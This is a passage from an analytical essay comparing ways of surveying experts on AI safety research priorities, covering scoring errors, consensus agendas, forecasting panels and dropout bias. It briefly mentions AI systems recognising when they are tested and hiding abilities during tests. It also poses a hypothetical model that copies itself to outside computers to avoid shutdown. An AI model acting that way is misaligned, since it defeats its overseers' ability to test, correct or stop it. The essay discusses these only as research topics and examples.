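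Weapons testing's second-place rank is even less stable. One more expert who answered 3 to both questions would have cut its score from 20.22 to 17.00 and dropped it to joint fourteenth. The same extra expert would have lowered the score for detecting hidden abilities, which had 16 raters, by only 0.66 points. That area would still have dropped from sixth to tenth, because the scores are so close together.

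The standard error of a promise score is roughly

√(*T*²*s*ᵢ²/*n*ᵢ + *I*²*s*ₜ²/*n*ₜ),

where *I* and *T* are the average importance and tractability, *s*ᵢ² and *s*ₜ² are the variances of the ratings, and *n*ᵢ and *n*ₜ count the raters. For the monitoring of AI agents the variances are 0.50 and 0.44, which gives a standard error of about 1.4. For the detection of hidden abilities they are 0.38 and 0.20, which gives about 0.8. The two scores differ by 1.1, less than the standard error of the difference, which is about 1.7. And these are two of the five areas on which the experts agreed most.

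Larger gaps between scores are more reliable. Feature and circuit analysis, which tries to work out what parts of a neural network do, scored 10.86 with a standard error of about 2.9. Agent monitoring scored 8.8 points higher, a gap of 2.7 standard errors. The survey can therefore help distinguish areas near the top from areas well down the list, but not first place from tenth. O'Brien and colleagues call the results directional.

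More raters would shrink these errors but wouldn't remove a bias in who does the rating. The main group of invitees had each been first author on a paper that O'Brien and colleagues used as an example of an area. An area's few raters may therefore include people who made their careers in it, and the anonymous answers don't show which raters did. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that future surveys ask respondents for their own research area. It would also help if every expert rated a handful of the same areas, because an organiser could then see whether hardware specialists, say, simply rate more harshly than testing specialists.

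For the same reason, it is unsurprising that 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a 4 or more on both questions. Respondents rated about ten areas on average, all from categories they had chosen themselves, and most people think something in their own field is worth $10 million. O'Brien and colleagues, however, take the result as a strong signal for funders.

The ratings also measure how strongly experts agree with a statement, not how large an effect they expect. Two experts can both answer "strongly agree" when one is sure that a line of work would cut the risk of severe harm by a tenth and the other is sure it would cut the risk by half. Multiplying such answers makes the ranking depend on how the organiser numbers them. Research on how language models reason scored 5.00 for importance and 3.50 for tractability, giving a promise score of 17.50, just ahead of evaluation methodology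 at 4.14 × 4.20 = 17.40. If the five answers had been numbered from 0 to 4 instead of from 1 to 5, the scores would have been 4.00 × 2.50 = 10.00 and 3.14 × 3.20 = 10.06, and the order would have reversed.

The published list of the 15 most promising areas also contains a mistake. O'Brien and colleagues state that they kept only areas that averaged at least 4 on both questions, but unexpected behaviour among interacting agents, in eleventh place, scored 3.86 on tractability, and how language models reason, in twelfth, scored 3.50. The latter also appears in their table of important areas that are hard to advance. The list omits two areas that meet both conditions, communication protocols (sixteenth in the full ranking) and aligning AI with the values of people who disagree (nineteenth). Replacing the two that fail with these would give exactly 15 areas that pass, so the published list seems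 to be the top 15 by promise score, without the filter applied.

Finally, 29 of the 105 areas have no rank because too few people rated them. They include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, as well as tests of whether AI can automate AI research. Ways to keep AI from concentrating power are also unranked, although Saeri and colleagues' panel put power centralisation among its five most severe risks. A funder who reads only the top of the table won't be able to tell these areas from low-rated ones.

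### Near-universal agreement in 2023

Schuett and colleagues' earlier survey, from the spring of 2023, had a different problem, which was that respondents agreed with nearly everything. It covered 50 practices that companies trying to build human-level AI might adopt to reduce risk, from hiring a chief risk officer to letting outsiders audit their models. For 49 of the 50, most respondents somewhat or strongly agreed that the companies should adopt the practice. Respondents disagreed in only 4.5 per cent of the 2,285 ratings. On a scale from −2 to 2, assessing risks before releasing a model averaged 1.9, and even the least popular practice, notifying other companies before a release, averaged 0.4.

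Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording contributed to the agreement. Two people can endorse outside audits while one imagines a week of supervised testing and the other imagines full access to the model and the power to block its release. The researchers didn't ask for reasons, so there is no way to tell whether this happened. They see the broad agreement as a foundation for others to work out the details.

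Respondents could also support one practice without giving up another, so a company that can fund only five of the 50 learns little from an average of 1.7 for one practice and 1.6 for another. A survey could capture these trade-offs by adapting Saeri and colleagues' method of spreading 100 points over several answers and asking experts to divide a budget between practices.

The survey is still valuable here because it reports company staff separately, and they made up about half of the sample (25 people, compared with 13 from universities and 13 from civil society). Company staff agreed more with the practices overall (1.54) than academics (1.16) or people from civil society (1.36). Schuett and colleagues report these differences as statistically significant, but they are less certain than the test suggests. The Mann-Whitney test pairs every observation in one group with every observation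 in the other, so its statistic for company staff and academics can't exceed 25 × 13 = 325 if each person counts as one observation. The reported value is 325,295, so the calculation must have treated every rating as a separate observation. Each person gave up to 50 ratings, so one respondent who tended to agree could be counted dozens of times.

None of the differences between the groups on individual practices was statistically significant, but the groups were so small that the survey could have detected only large differences. Average support among company staff was lower than in other groups for some constraints and higher for others. Company staff were less supportive than the others of pausing development when dangerous abilities turn up (1.4, compared with 1.9), and less supportive than academics of notifying a government body before releasing a powerful system (0.5, compared with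 1.5). But they were more supportive than academics of letting rival companies scrutinise their work (1.2, compared with 0.3).

Schuett and colleagues chose these 25 people for their knowledge of safety and governance, so they don't represent typical developers. Many of them are probably safety researchers inside companies, who belong to both groups.

### Agendas that rivals write together

Survey respondents can only rank what the organiser put on the list. Respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey proposed 16 further research directions, and respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey proposed 50 further practices, but too late for anyone to rate them. People who write an agenda together can add a missing topic to the next draft, split one that is too broad, and explain what stands in the way of progress. Competitors who write one together can also look for work that they all want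 done without first agreeing on whose view of the risks is right.

The *Singapore Consensus* is the main example in AI safety. In 2025 a planning committee of eight academics, from universities and institutes in North America, China and Singapore, wrote a consultation draft. They drew on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by 33 governments, and on existing lists of research priorities, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI safety institute. The committee sent the draft to everyone due to attend a conference in Singapore on 26 April, and revised it over several rounds of comments. The participants used key terms in different ways, so the writers added a glossary and stated that its definitions were meant only for that document.

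The central idea of the *Singapore Consensus* agenda is "areas of mutual interest", which it defines as research and information that developers would themselves benefit from sharing widely, even with competitors. The model is aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but exchange safety information because a crash frightens passengers away from both. Examples from AI include methods for evaluating risks, standards for managing them, and carefully defined risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a company must act.

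The reasoning can be put as a condition. Suppose a company has a safety method that would lower the probability of a serious accident at a rival by Δ*q*. Such an accident would cost the company itself an amount *H*, through lost public trust and hurried regulation, and sharing the method would give up a competitive advantage worth *L*. Sharing pays when

Δ*q* × *H* > *L*.

If the accident would cost the company $5 billion and the method makes it one percentage point less likely, the company gains by sharing the method as long as the lost advantage, *L*, is worth less than $50 million. A better test for dangerous abilities will often meet this condition, but a training method that makes models both safer and more useful may not, because *L* could be very large.

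The second edition began as an update of the 2025 text. The organisers sent the draft to a steering committee of 14 and to everyone taking part in a conference on 18 and 19 May 2026, and as before took comments in writing and in person. More than 100 people from 13 countries attended, up from 11 countries the year before. The committee now included the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and an official from Singapore's technology regulator. Contributors also included staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, none of which appears in the 2025 list of contributors.

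The content changed as well:

- The 2025 edition sorted research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. The 2026 edition adds a fourth, societal resilience, which means preparing society for the failures and misuse that get past the other three. It had been a subsection under control, and the writers promoted it because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough.
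- The new edition singles out three groups of problems as critical after the past year's developments. These are the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, sexual abuse material and biological or chemical weapons; models whose weights anyone can download and alter; and systems that undermine testing and oversight, for example by recognising when they are being tested.
- A new overview translates the research topics into seven policy areas, such as child safety and biological security.
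- A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, among them giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it.

The promotion of societal resilience shows that rewriting a text can bring in topics that a fixed questionnaire leaves out. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately limited their list to work on a model or its immediate surroundings, so their respondents could not rate the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which the 2026 edition recommends as a defence against biological attacks.

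### What an agreed text leaves out

O'Brien and colleagues point out that the 2025 edition, like other overviews of the field, doesn't rank research directions. The 2026 edition's overview by policy area calls the agenda "prioritised", and its writers selected topics they consider urgent. But it lists more than 30 of them, without scores, costs or an order. A foundation with $10 million to spend would learn that better cyber tests and DNA screening are both priorities, and would need another way to choose between them.

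The procedure naturally produces long lists, because participants have little reason to oppose adding a topic and removing one offends whoever proposed it. Readers therefore can't tell whether everyone thought a topic was vital or just didn't mind including it.

The text doesn't record dissent either. Both editions aim to gather points of broad consensus, so the writers have reason to soften a divisive proposal until nobody objects, or to drop it. Their accounts of the process describe several rounds of comments but not who objected to what, or which topics were dropped. The 2026 edition welcomes the high level of agreement among experts from different companies and countries, but a document compiled from points of agreement can't show how much agreement there was. Anyone drafting a joint text can also be tempted to use the abstract wording that Schuett and colleagues worried about. For example,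 companies and governments can all support research on thresholds for unacceptable risk while having very different thresholds in mind.

Commenting in person also removes anonymity. The participants took part as individuals, and the 2025 edition states that their views don't necessarily reflect those of their organisations, but it lists their names and employers. An engineer who doubts her company's safeguards would have to say so in front of competitors and regulators, or in comments that the organisers could trace to her.

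### A workshop of 22 experts

Smaller groups can record more of their disagreement. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop for 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, probability and governance, held by researchers from the non-profit SaferAI and several other institutions. The workshop covered how to estimate the likelihood and size of the harm an AI system could cause, mainly through cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some forms of loss of control. The resulting agenda groups the open questions under five headings and ends with a short, unranked list of research that would help soon, such as common standards for reporting test results and tests designed around specific ways of causing harm.

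Jackson and colleagues report several points on which the participants didn't agree. The group reached no consensus on how often an organisation should update its risk estimates, though most thought that a fixed schedule was not enough and that new evidence should trigger an update. Some were uneasy about replacing human experts with language models, but there was also strong interest in finding out whether it would work. Nobody resolved how to validate a model of catastrophes that haven't happened, when waiting for one would defeat the purpose. These remarks are more useful to a researcher than a consensus would be, because they show where an experiment or an argument could change minds. But the paper refers to "some participants" without giving numbers, so a reader can't tell whether two people were uneasy or twelve.

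The workshop paper also aims to separate questions that need data from those that need clearer concepts or new institutions, and to identify which must be answered first. For example, researchers could keep a risk estimate current by tracking the assumptions behind it, but only if they can see incident reports and records of how people misuse models. The technical work therefore requires an agreement on sharing information first. A promise score would not show this dependency because it rates each area separately.

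One weakness is that the organisers wrote up the workshop themselves and added their own analysis. The paper compares two leading methods of estimating risk, and its authors include the lead developers of both. They know the methods well, but a group that favoured a third approach might have listed different open questions. The planning committee in Singapore had a similar influence on the result, since participants who receive a finished draft tend to edit it rather than start again.

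The workshop's participants discussed whether AI needs a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines the work of many research groups into one agreed assessment. They noted that the panel's reliance on consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer cautious estimates of risk. AI companies would have similar reasons to play down the risks of their own systems. The participants thought that broad participation makes an agenda more legitimate but also makes agreement harder and gives interested parties more chances to apply pressure. A small group works faster but may struggle to win trust or get the information it needs.

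Organisers could recover much of the missing information by adding a survey to the conference. Suppose each of 100 participants had privately rated every topic in the draft before arriving. If the ratings of a topic had a standard deviation of 1, their average would have a standard error of 0.1, compared with 0.58 for an area with three raters. The organisers could have published the spread of ratings and reported company staff as a group, and participants could have disagreed without speaking up. The most likely obstacle is the companies, which may be happy to sign a list of shared priorities but less willing to have their own staff's low ratings of some of them published.

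## The case for measuring disagreement instead of seeking consensus

Jackson and colleagues recorded their workshop's unresolved disputes alongside its agenda. Some organisers go further and make disputes the main subject of the panel. They think a panel is most useful when it finds where groups disagree, why, and what evidence would change their minds.

A single summary figure can hide a split that matters for planning. In a study described below, one group put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 per cent and the other at 0.12 per cent. If the groups were the same size, the average would be about 10 per cent, which is close to neither view. Supporters of Delphi also care about showing such splits, and Saeri and colleagues say that repeated rounds bring out genuine disagreement. But an organiser working towards a consensus threshold will be tempted to treat any remaining disagreement as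 a failure.

Organisers can also create agreement by their choice of participants. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that the organisers of one poll had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and had given them memos by leading supporters of those ideas. The results then appeared as agreement among the field's leaders. The commenter guessed that the group represented about 30 per cent of thinking on the subject. That is one person's impression, but a poll of like-minded people would show agreement whether or not the wider field agreed.

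The other argument is that forecasts can be scored. Suppose an expert gives an event a probability *p*. A common penalty is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't. If she really believes the probability is *r*, her expected penalty is

*r*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *r*)*p*²,

which is smallest when *p* = *r*, so she does best by reporting what she believes. No later event can show that a priority rating should have been 3 instead of 4. Nor can a scoring rule do much for forecasts about the year 2100, since nobody will collect the reward in time for it to matter.

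### A tournament between experts and forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts, has done much of the work in this tradition. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people. About half were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams made up only of specialists or only of superforecasters. Each team of superforecasters then merged with a team of specialists, debated again and submitted new forecasts. The two groups still disagreed substantially about the risk of a biological catastrophe.

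Outcomes are now known for 38 of the 172 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
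| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists gave each of the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. All four outcomes resulted from language models improving faster than expected, so they are more like one piece of evidence than four. If they were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give about 65, which would be strong evidence that the specialists understood AI progress better.

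The specialists did worse on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. In these examples, the specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. Over all 38 questions, specialists answering in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters.

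The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks. With 169 people, the study would very probably have detected a true correlation above about 0.25, so the result counts against a strong link. It could have missed a weak one, particularly because 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly. The better forecasters were therefore not clearly more or less worried than the rest, and the record so far doesn't settle the dispute about catastrophe.

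The results also give pooling some support. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, although it didn't beat a simple extrapolation of past trends. An organiser can publish the pooled forecast for questions that need one number and still report each group's forecast separately.

### Looking for evidence that would move both sides

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to study what divides them. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. The concerned participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent.

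The participants heard a great deal of new information and many opposing arguments, but their beliefs did not change dramatically. The study makes it unlikely that either side simply hadn't heard the other's case. The journalist Dylan Matthews goes a little too far, though, in concluding that differences in information or in exposure to other views can't explain the dispute, because people can hear the same argument and still differ over which sources to trust or how much evidence an unprecedented claim requires. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), a journal article by most of the same researchers, presents the work as an exploration of the limits of adversarial collaboration.

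These 22 people took part because they disagreed, so the gap between their views doesn't show how far apart developers and safety researchers typically are. But if people this far apart barely change their minds, an organiser shouldn't count on a few rounds of comments to reconcile a panel's most divided members.

When the two sides can't persuade each other, they may still agree on what future evidence would matter. Forecasters call an uncertain question a "crux" if its answer would change someone's view of a larger question. In a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, an institute staff member argued that such questions have a high value of information.

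A person's answers about a crux have to fit together. If *q* is the probability she gives to the crux event, *p*₁ her estimate of the risk if it happens and *p*₀ her estimate if it doesn't, then her present estimate must be

*p* = *q* × *p*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *p*₀.

Suppose the event is that, by 2030, independent testers catch an AI model copying itself to outside computers to avoid being shut down. These are invented answers from two people:

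| | Risk now | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 20% | 40% | 26% | 16% |
| Sceptic | 0.1% | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |

If the event doesn't happen, the gap between the sceptic's estimate and the concerned person's shrinks from about 20 percentage points to about 16. If it does, the sceptic's estimate rises tenfold and the gap grows to 25 points, but the concerned person's estimate is now 26 times the sceptic's instead of 200 times. The event therefore brings their estimates closer by ratio but not by difference, so an organiser should say which measure counts before collecting any answers.

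The example also shows what to look for in a crux. The two people expect different things by 2030, so one of them is likely to be surprised, and both have said in advance how that would affect their views. Developers and safety researchers could answer the same four questions about, say, whether models hide their abilities during tests. If both groups said that a certain experiment would change their ratings, that would be a good reason to run it.

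### A panel that answers every month

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, tracks disagreements over time. It surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) says the panel aims to map what these groups believe about AI and why. Members also help write the questions. For example, the organisers asked them to list AI's cognitive limitations in their own words, then turned the most common answers into a forecasting question for the next survey.

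In its eighth survey, in April and May 2026, the panel repeated a question from nine months earlier about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. The scale ranks technologies by their impact, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.36 to 0.17. About 74 per cent of individuals stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15 per cent rose and 11 per cent fell by more than that. An organiser who looked only at the averages would miss these larger changes, many of which cancelled out.

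Nine months of news may thus have brought the groups closer on this question, but the comparison with the adversarial collaboration is loose. The size of AI's impact is less divisive than human extinction, and LEAP has no comparison group that was cut off from the news.

The same survey asked about a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of software task, in hours of human expert work, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the record had risen by more than four fifths of the increase that the median expert had expected by the end of the year.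 Members who answered in the survey's last three days could have known this result, so the forecasts made without it may have been lower still.

Underestimates of this kind are common but not universal. The Forecasting Research Institute had already found them among both specialists and superforecasters in its 2022 tournament. In a different survey, which asked for forecasts about 2025, the median forecast was about right on two tests of AI ability and fairly close on two more, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* traces that error partly to respondents who relied on a sense that the test was hard and didn't extrapolate from earlier scores. The organisers would have had little idea what caused the error if respondents hadn't written down their reasons.

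In the ninth survey, held in May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of the people alive within a five-year period. If AI progress is slow up to 2030, the median estimate is 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If progress is rapid, it is 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

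Asking about each scenario separately helps to locate a disagreement. Suppose two people both accept the median figures for 2100, which are 10 per cent if progress is rapid and 2 per cent if it is slow. If we ignore the scenarios in between, someone who gives rapid progress a 10 per cent chance has an overall estimate of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 per cent, while someone who gives it a 60 per cent chance arrives at 6.8 per cent. They agree about how dangerous any given technology is and differ only about how soon it will exist, so events up to 2030 will settle their dispute. If they had agreed about the pace and disagreed about the danger, faster benchmark progress would have raised both estimates without settling the dispute.

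In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. But some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, while others were less confident that this would happen. Researchers could study this disagreement now by looking at how governments have responded to warnings about other technologies.

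The panel has also shown how much a forecast's result can depend on its exact wording. In the ninth survey, panelists estimated when the American, British or EU authorities would restrict an AI model's first public release on safety grounds, and the median answer was a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count because the models had already been released, so a forecaster who had expected governments to step in soon gets no credit, despite being right about their willingness to act.

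In its published summaries, the institute groups the panel's specialists as "experts" and compares them with superforecasters and the public. These results therefore don't show how company staff differ from safety researchers, though the same questions could be used to measure that difference.

### Asking each group to predict the other's answers

Measuring what two groups believe doesn't show whether either group knows what the other believes. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, which compared a panel of 15 researchers with a wider community, reports that people the organisers spoke to had very different intuitions about where that community stood, so some of those intuitions must have been wrong.

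The test is easy to add to a survey. Each member rates a problem, then predicts the average rating of her own group and of the other group. The software company AE Studio asked questions like these in 2024. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. A companion survey covered effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible. The two surveys reached about 375 people in total, according to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*.

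The alignment researchers tended not to see making AI more capable and working on alignment as mutually exclusive, but they wrongly predicted that their community would. Both groups also overestimated how much their communities value intelligence compared with qualities such as collaboration and work ethic. A researcher who thinks her colleagues disapprove of joint projects with capability teams may avoid proposing one, even if most of them would welcome it.

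Another possible explanation is that people who are relaxed about capabilities research were more likely to fill in the survey. Respondents were predicting the views of a community, but Berg and colleagues could compare the predictions only with the answers of people who chose to respond, so the predictions may have been closer to the truth than they looked. An organiser can reduce this problem by asking panel members to predict the answers of the panel itself and telling them who is on it.

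AE Studio's example is about how well people know their own community. To adapt it for developers and safety researchers, an organiser would have each group predict the other group's views as well as its own, then compare the errors. If developers are off by 0.4 points about other developers and by 1.5 points about safety researchers, the difference indicates how much less well they know the other group.

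The organiser should also calculate each person's error before averaging. Suppose safety researchers rate a problem 3.5 on average, and that half the developers guess that this average is 2 and half guess 5. The developers' average guess is right, although every developer is wrong by 1.5 points. The formula |*p* − *s*|, which compares the developers' average guess with the safety researchers' average rating, would give zero, indicating no misperception.

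The target of a guess has to be reliable too. If only nine company employees rate a problem and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard error of 0.33. A safety researcher whose guess is off by a third of a point may have been right about the companies' staff as a whole, with the error coming only from which nine took part.

LEAP uses a similar test. To find out when human-level AI will arrive, it asked members how likely it is that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The median expert answered 80 per cent. With this wording, the institute doesn't have to decide for itself whether a future system qualifies. But the answer depends on members' beliefs about their colleagues as well as about the technology. A member who is certain that the technology will exist, but expects half the panel to deny it, might answer 50 per cent. So might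 a member who thinks the technology has only an even chance of existing by then. Asking members separately for their own forecast and for a prediction of the panel's vote would distinguish the two cases.

### What a funder can do with a map of disagreement

Critics reply that measuring disagreement does not tell a funder what to pay for. A foundation with $10 million might learn that safety researchers are more worried than developers about deceptive models, and that neither group realises how much they disagree. It would still not know whether to fund a test for deception or better protection for model weights. Forecasters have made similar complaints about their own field. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) suggests that the main difficulty may be using forecasts rather than producing accurate ones. Paal observes in *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision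 making* that the methods that reliably improve forecasts are not widely used in practical decisions.

A forecast can fall just short of being useful when it is separated from the experts' reasons. In the tenth LEAP survey, conducted in June and July 2026, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that many members doubted that treatments discovered by AI would be a key factor in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep deaths high. A donor who saw only the numbers might fund AI drug discovery, but these reasons support funding clinics at least as strongly.

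One remedy is to ask for forecasts that depend on the funder's choice. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* argues that such conditional forecasts speak directly to policy, but warns that they differ from forecasts of what the policy would cause. Suppose a grant for deception research would cut the chance of a serious incident by a quarter, from 20 to 15 per cent in a future where models often deceive people and from 4 to 3 per cent in a future where they rarely do. The two futures are equally likely, and funders make the grant 80 per cent of the time in the dangerous one and 20 per cent of the time in the safe one. Then the chance of an incident is

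- 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 3 = 12.6 per cent if they make the grant, and
- 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 4 = 7.2 per cent if they don't.

A panel would report these figures if it were accurate, but a careless reader would conclude from them that the research causes incidents. The organiser can prevent this misreading by asking members to imagine that a lottery decides whether the grant goes ahead, because a lottery's result doesn't depend on how dangerous the models are.

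Supporters of measuring disagreement can also argue that it helps a funder decide when to pay for more evidence before choosing a project. Suppose a deception test would prevent 100 units of harm if the safety researchers are right and 10 if the developers are, while protecting model weights would prevent 40 in either case. A funder who trusts both groups equally expects the test to prevent 55 units, so she picks it. If she could find out who was right before choosing, she would expect to prevent 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70 units, so finding out is worth up to 15 units. If protecting weights would prevent only 5 units, she would fund the test whoever was right, so the disagreement wouldn't affect her decision.

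But this calculation requires estimates of how much harm each project would prevent, which a survey of beliefs about AI doesn't collect. It also works only if evidence can settle the dispute. If the groups differ in their values rather than their forecasts, the funder has to make the choice herself.

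## Who declines, who drops out and how this changes the result

A panel's results describe only the experts who answered. Some experts decline or ignore the invitation (nonresponse), and others answer the first round but not the last (attrition). Either can change the result even if no one changes their mind. The AI panels lost far more people to nonresponse than to attrition.

### Participation in the AI panels

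| Panel | Invited | Took part | Finished | Staff of developer companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 272-expert study of AI risks | 826 (traceable invitations only) | 163 of the 826 (20%); 272 in total | 214 of 272 (79%) | 9 of the 227 who named a type of employer (4.0%) |
| Survey of 105 research areas | 515 | 53 (10.3%) | Single round | Not reported |
| Survey of 50 safety practices | 92 | 51 (55%) | Single round | 25 of 51 (49%) |
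| Study of AI forecasting research | 32 | 15 (47%) | 12 of 15 rated the list (80%) | Not reported; 4 of 15 worked in industry |

Saeri and colleagues could trace only some of their invitations to the first panel. The other 109 members came through a public form or professional networks, and nobody knows how many people saw those appeals and ignored them. The 4 per cent from frontier companies is also uncertain, because 45 members didn't name a type of employer. The true share could be anywhere from 3.3 per cent, if none of the 45 worked at a frontier company, to 20 per cent, if all of them did. The higher figure is very unlikely, but frontier company employees have more reason than most to leave that question blank, because their employers are often in the news.

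Of the 227, 45 per cent worked at universities, 24 per cent at other research organisations, 13 per cent at other companies and 5 per cent in government. Of the members who gave a region, 79 per cent were in North America or Europe. Only 17 people were in Asia, so we can learn little from the panel about developers at Chinese companies.

O'Brien and colleagues, who ran the survey of 105 research areas, report a response rate of 10.6 per cent, but 53 responses from 515 invitees is 10.3 per cent. The true rate may be lower still, because they suspect that some recipients forwarded the survey, so the 53 may include people who weren't invited. Of the 43 respondents who described themselves, about half were academics and over a quarter did research in industry. The industry category doesn't separate companies that build general-purpose AI from other companies.

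Nonresponse also varied by field, so balanced invitations can still produce an unbalanced panel. O'Brien and colleagues invited roughly equal numbers of specialists for each category of research, and in February they approached another 45 people in categories with few answers. All 20 areas under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy still went unranked.

Schuett and colleagues' survey of safety practices, which had a 55 per cent response rate, shows that company staff will answer in reasonable numbers. But it was short and went to specialists, so it doesn't show how many ordinary engineers would reply.

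If the 163 traceable members of the 272-expert panel stayed at the same rate as the rest of the panel, about 128 of the 826 people invited finished. The organisers lost 663 people before the first round and about 35 afterwards. Most losses also came before people joined in a four-round study of how to report teaching in evidence-based medicine and related fields. *A Delphi survey to determine how educational interventions for evidence-based practice* reports that 36 of the 105 people invited joined and 27 answered every round.

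A panel is probably better off without people who decline because they feel they lack the expertise. *Defining Quality Standards for Intensive Home Based Treatment Programs for Youth* reports that 12 of 150 invitees declined for this reason in a study of standards for treating young people with serious emotional disorders at home. But the 17 published researchers who turned down Gruetzemacher and colleagues' forecasting study were a real loss.

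### How dropout can create agreement

Imagine that 70 of 100 panel members favour more work on deceptive models in the first round and 30 oppose it. In the last round, 63 of the 70 supporters return but only 16 of the 30 opponents. Support is now 63 out of 79, or 80 per cent. If the consensus threshold is 75 per cent, the organiser will report a consensus that didn't exist before, although no member has changed their mind.

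The odds of support (supporters divided by opponents) make the general rule simple. If a share *r*₁ of supporters and a share *r*₀ of opponents return, then

odds among those who stay = original odds × *r*₁/*r*₀.

In this example, support starts at 70 per cent, so the odds of support are 70/30 = 2.33. 90 per cent of supporters and 53 per cent of opponents return, which multiplies the odds by 1.69 and raises them to 3.94, or 80 per cent support. If both groups returned at the same rate, support would stay at 70 per cent however many people left.

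Dropout can create apparent consensus even under the stricter thresholds in the 272-expert study. Suppose 85 of 100 members answer within a point of the median in the first round, short of the 90 per cent that the study requires. If 72 of those 85 return, along with 8 of the other 15, and nobody changes their answer, the share within range becomes 72/80, or exactly 90 per cent. The panel has lost 20 per cent of its members, a rate that *Developing a Core Outcome Set and a Core Outcome Measurement Set*, a plan for a Delphi study on physical restraint in intensive care, describes as generally acceptable. Keeping dropout to that rate is therefore little protection if the people who leave differ from those who stay.

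An organiser can work out how far dropout might have changed a result. If a share *r* of the original panel stays and a share *a* of those people support an item, support in the whole panel lies between

*ra* and *ra* + (1 − *r*).

The lower bound assumes that everyone who left was opposed, and the upper bound that they were all in favour. In Saeri and colleagues' study, 214 of the 272 panellists stayed, so *r* was 0.787. If 80 per cent of those who stayed supported an item, support in the original panel was between 0.787 × 0.8 = 63 per cent and 0.63 + 0.213 = 84 per cent. The true figure is unlikely to be at either limit, but an item reported as having 80 per cent support may have had the support of less than two thirds of the original panel.

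The same calculation is much less informative for nonresponse. If only 20 per cent of the people invited take part and 80 per cent of them support a priority, support among everyone invited could be anywhere from 16 to 96 per cent. The width of this range always equals the share of people missing, so a 10 per cent response rate leaves a range of 90 points.

It is more realistic to assume a moderate difference between the people who answered and those who didn't. The error in the reported support is then

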